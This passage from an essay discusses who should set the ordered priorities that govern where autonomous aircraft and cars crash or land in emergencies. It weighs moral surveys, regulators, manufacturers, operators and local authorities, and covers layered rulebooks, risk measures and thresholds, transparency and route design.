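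The preference for people over animals agrees with both Ethan and the German code. Ethan's labels do not count victims, so they cannot express the preference for saving more people. The preference for the young contradicts the German ban on distinctions by age, and it was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries. A government that adopted the majority's answers would have to give up a protection that Germany treats as basic, and the rules for whom an aircraft should spare might change when it crosses a border.

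The answers are also an uncertain guide to what people would accept in practice. Dennis and Fisher note that small changes in how a dilemma is presented can greatly change people's judgements. *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* argues that such experiments often lack real-world validity and proposes virtual reality or simulation to involve participants more in their choices. For a forced landing, a more realistic experiment would show a blurred figure in a field and an uncertain chance of reaching it, instead of naming the victims beforehand.

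Surveys are better at revealing disagreement than at resolving it. If nearly everyone puts people above property, a regulator can adopt that priority with some confidence. But somebody still has to decide when opinion divides, for example over cattle and power lines, and should give reasons to the people whose view is rejected.

### Manufacturers and operators

A manufacturer knows its aircraft better than any regulator does and can correct a bad policy within days. Its responsibility for the product also gives it a reason to be careful, but can distort the order, because a company benefits from reducing the harms it will have to pay for.

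In one experiment, Censi and colleagues show how this could happen. A car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead moving slowly towards it, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car cannot brake in time. If its rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to slow down and hits the other vehicle at a lower speed. If the rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding those caused by others, the car stays in its lane and has a faster collision for which the other driver is to blame.

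There is a reasonable case for the second order, since drivers who keep to their lane should be able to rely on others doing the same. But the company that sells the car also gains from it, and an outsider cannot tell from the order which reason decided it. Censi and colleagues, who worked for such a company, concluded that engineers should not choose the priorities that concern safety and liability. They wanted national and global regulations to set those priorities after an informed public debate.

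Operators know things about a flight that the manufacturer and regulator can't foresee. Suppose a drone is carrying the only matching blood for a patient in surgery. Under a policy that treats cargo as ordinary property, the drone would sacrifice the blood to save a parked car. The hospital would be right to want a different order for that flight. But if every operator could make the same exception, a parcel company might also classify its deliveries as essential. The regulator could define the exception and require evidence for it, while the operator decides when a flight qualifies.

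*The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) discusses whether everyone should have the same "ethics settings". The case for common settings is stronger for unmanned aircraft than for cars. A car's owner may be sitting in it and has a personal stake in how it protects its occupants. Nobody is inside an unmanned aircraft, so an operator's private settings would mostly distribute risk among strangers.

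### Local authorities

NASA's EVAA gives control to the safety monitor reporting the worst consequence, and it loads its rules from an outside source. Skoog said on Aviation Week's podcast that the rules come from a regulator or whoever has authority over the area where the aircraft operates. The presenter, Graham Warwick, imagined a delivery aircraft that crosses open country in Oklahoma and picks up local privacy and noise rules when it enters Tulsa's airspace.

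Local people know which meadow hosts a market on Saturdays and which road leads to the hospital. They can also hold local officials to account more easily than a distant agency. *Make Room for Robots* (Moe and Andrews, 2026) makes a similar case for robots on city streets. City officials can use existing tools, such as food cart permits, and respond to public demands for clear rules of behaviour, consultation and safety data. Draft international standards already include rules for how robots should stand aside for people and keep a "shy distance" from them.

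The comparison has limits. A pavement robot can stop at the city boundary, while a gliding aircraft may cross several jurisdictions on its way down. In the United States, the federal government regulates airspace safety, so cities have more control over where drones take off and land than over how they fly. A town also has an incentive to protect its own land at its neighbour's expense, so an aircraft near a boundary could have two opposite orders to follow.

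Local authorities are therefore better placed to supply facts than to rank the principles. A town can notify aircraft that a meadow will be full of people on Saturday. A national order can then set how much weight that fact carries, so that people in the neighbouring town have the same protection.

### Setting the order in layers

No single party has the authority, knowledge and speed to write the whole policy, but the work can be divided into layers. In Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, the mathematician Konstantin Slutsky explains that the law can set some base priorities and the company that builds a robot can add more, as long as they are consistent with the base. Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli set out the underlying theory in *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks* (February 2026).

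An aircraft regulator might enact three priorities:

- harm to people is worse than any other harm
- damage to critical infrastructure is worse than damage to other property
- harm to animals is worse than damage to property other than infrastructure

Animals and infrastructure are therefore unranked against each other, and a manufacturer may rank them either way. It may also add new principles at the bottom, such as protecting the aircraft and its cargo, but it may not move the aircraft above a stranger's greenhouse. A regulator can check this mechanically by comparing the two orders pair by pair, which means checking only 15 pairs for six principles.

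The arrangement also helps after an accident, because an investigator can ask whether the aircraft followed the public priorities and, if it did, whether the manufacturer's additions caused the harm. Iowa State University quotes Wongpiromsarn on how this helps regulators and courts, which need to determine whether a robot followed the rules people said mattered most.

How well a split between law and manufacturers works depends on which priorities the law sets. Slutsky's example is a law that makes "avoid harming humans or property" the top priority and lets manufacturers decide whether staying in the lane matters more than staying away from the kerb. That division is sensible for a car on an ordinary road, but in a forced landing it would leave the hardest choice to the manufacturer, because landing on a person and landing on a barn would both violate the top priority.

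Similarly, in the example with three priorities, one manufacturer's aircraft could land among cattle to spare a power line while another's did the opposite. A farmer could reasonably object that the herd's safety depended on the brand of drone. Censi and colleagues call the lower priorities "implementation details", which suits the choice between protecting the aircraft and protecting its cargo but not a choice between two outsiders' losses. A better boundary would put every harm to outsiders in the public layer and leave manufacturers and operators to rank their own losses.

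Even a complete, publicly set order of principles leaves designers room to make their own judgements about risk. Wongpiromsarn proposes that a designer could take a regulator's rulebook, written to judge events afterwards, and adapt it for planning by giving each rule a measure of risk and an acceptable threshold. Any risk below the threshold counts as zero.

Two manufacturers can both put people at the top of the order and the aircraft at the bottom, yet have their aircraft act differently in the same emergency. Suppose an aircraft can land in a field, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring someone, or in a pond, which would wreck it but put nobody at risk. If one manufacturer tolerates a 1-in-1,000 chance of injury, its aircraft lands in the field. If the other tolerates only one in a million, its aircraft lands in the pond.

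The measure of risk can also change the choice. Suppose a landing on a village green has a 5% chance of injuring ten people and otherwise injures nobody, while a landing on a footpath is certain to injure one person. The table applies four measures that Wongpiromsarn's method allows, with a threshold of zero.

| Measure of risk | Village green | Footpath | Site chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of injuries | 0.5 | 1 | Village green |
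| Value at risk: the number that injuries have at least a 90% chance of not exceeding | 0 | 1 | Village green |
| Conditional value at risk: the average over the worst 10% of outcomes | 5 | 1 | Footpath |
| Worst case | 10 | 1 | Footpath |

By the second measure, landing on the green carries no danger, because 95% of landings there injure nobody. If a regulator ranks people first but lets manufacturers choose the measure and the threshold, the manufacturers still make much of the decision. For the most serious principles, the public layer should include the ranking, the measure and the threshold.

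### Policies that the people below cannot read

Even when a legitimate authority sets the order, the people it affects may not know what it is. The planner has no access to the Ethan agent's ranks, and if the operator doesn't publish them either, people under the route can't object to them. The owner of the conservatory in the earlier example would learn that the order put protecting the aircraft above protecting other people's property only after the aircraft had landed on the conservatory.

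An operator could withhold the policy from the planner and still file it with the regulator, who would check it in confidence. The regulator would catch an order of principles that breaks the law, but residents would not be able to argue that the law itself ranks harms badly. Publishing the policy would let them do so, but the company that runs the planner could then read it too.

The layered arrangement reduces this conflict. The ranking of harms to outsiders could be public, since outsiders are the ones who need to contest it. The operator could keep its ranking of aircraft, cargo and schedule private, since that part is most likely to have commercial value.

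Secrecy might also prevent abuse, but hiding the priority given to people would protect very little, because the public already expects pilots to avoid hitting anyone. A landowner could still put dummies in a field to divert aircraft elsewhere. The better defence is a perception system that can tell a dummy from a person, together with a penalty for setting such traps.

Publishing the order is of little use unless somebody has to respond to objections. A resident needs a body to complain to, a right to reasons, and records of what the aircraft did. Keeping such records is feasible. The German guidelines call for a black box in automated cars, and the Ethan prototype already records which plans it has tried. If the operator also kept the planner's labels, an investigator could reconstruct why the aircraft chose one site over another. The findings would come too late to help the person harmed,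 but they could lead to a change in the order before later flights.

### Designing aircraft to avoid the choice

Luuk van Dijk, founder of Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight control systems for autonomous air taxis, doubts that engineers should focus on such choices. In the Flying magazine article *How Will Self-Flying Aircraft Make Ethical Choices?*, he opposes "a system that has to choose every time it lands, who to kill". He points out that human pilots rarely get to weigh two bad options calmly. A machine has an advantage because it can keep a plan ready for a failure before it happens.

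He also thinks flying offers more ways to avoid a collision than driving. A car in a narrow street may have nowhere to turn, while an aircraft can usually stay away from anything it detects until it has confirmed that it should land there. Roff (2018) makes a related point about cars in *The folly of trolleys*, arguing that attention to trolley problems has distracted experts from design choices that matter far more morally.

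Much of this is right, and aviation law already supports it. The minimum-altitude rule requires pilots to keep a safe landing possible before anything fails. A designer could require the same of an unmanned aircraft's route. An aircraft that glides 10 metres for every metre of height it loses can reach sites up to 1,200 metres away from a height of 120 metres in still air. The route planner could reject any path that goes further than that from an empty field. Planning routes this way would probably save more people than any refinement of the ranks.

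Better route planning would not remove the need for ordered principles. A field that was empty when the planner checked it may be full of walkers when the engine fails, or a second failure may shorten the glide. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 forced landings would leave the aircraft with no harmless site, and better routes reduce that number to 10. The order would then matter in a tenth as many emergencies, but in those ten the aircraft would still have to choose among sites where landing would cause harm.

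Preparing a plan in advance also involves a choice. If the aircraft is passing between a school and a power station, its software needs some basis for choosing which direction to store in the plan. In the same article, Fisher gives an example much like the low-fuel case, in which the aircraft uses an ordered list to choose an empty road instead of a car park beside a school or a field full of animals. The aircraft would need that order just as much if it made the decision long before the emergency.

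Leaving the choice to a person is another way to avoid programming it. Wisk Aero, which is developing self-flying air taxis, plans to have an operator on the ground for every flight. Its head of autonomy, Jonathan Lovegren, told *Flying* magazine that this person would monitor the flight and direct where it goes, while the aircraft could make immediate decisions for safety. A forced landing may require such a decision, particularly if the radio link fails along with the engine.

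Van Dijk's objection is therefore strongest as advice about where to put effort. It also suggests that the public should have its say before take-off, since nobody on the ground can challenge an aircraft's choice once it is descending. An operator can show the planned route and emergency sites to a regulator or a town while there is still time to move them.
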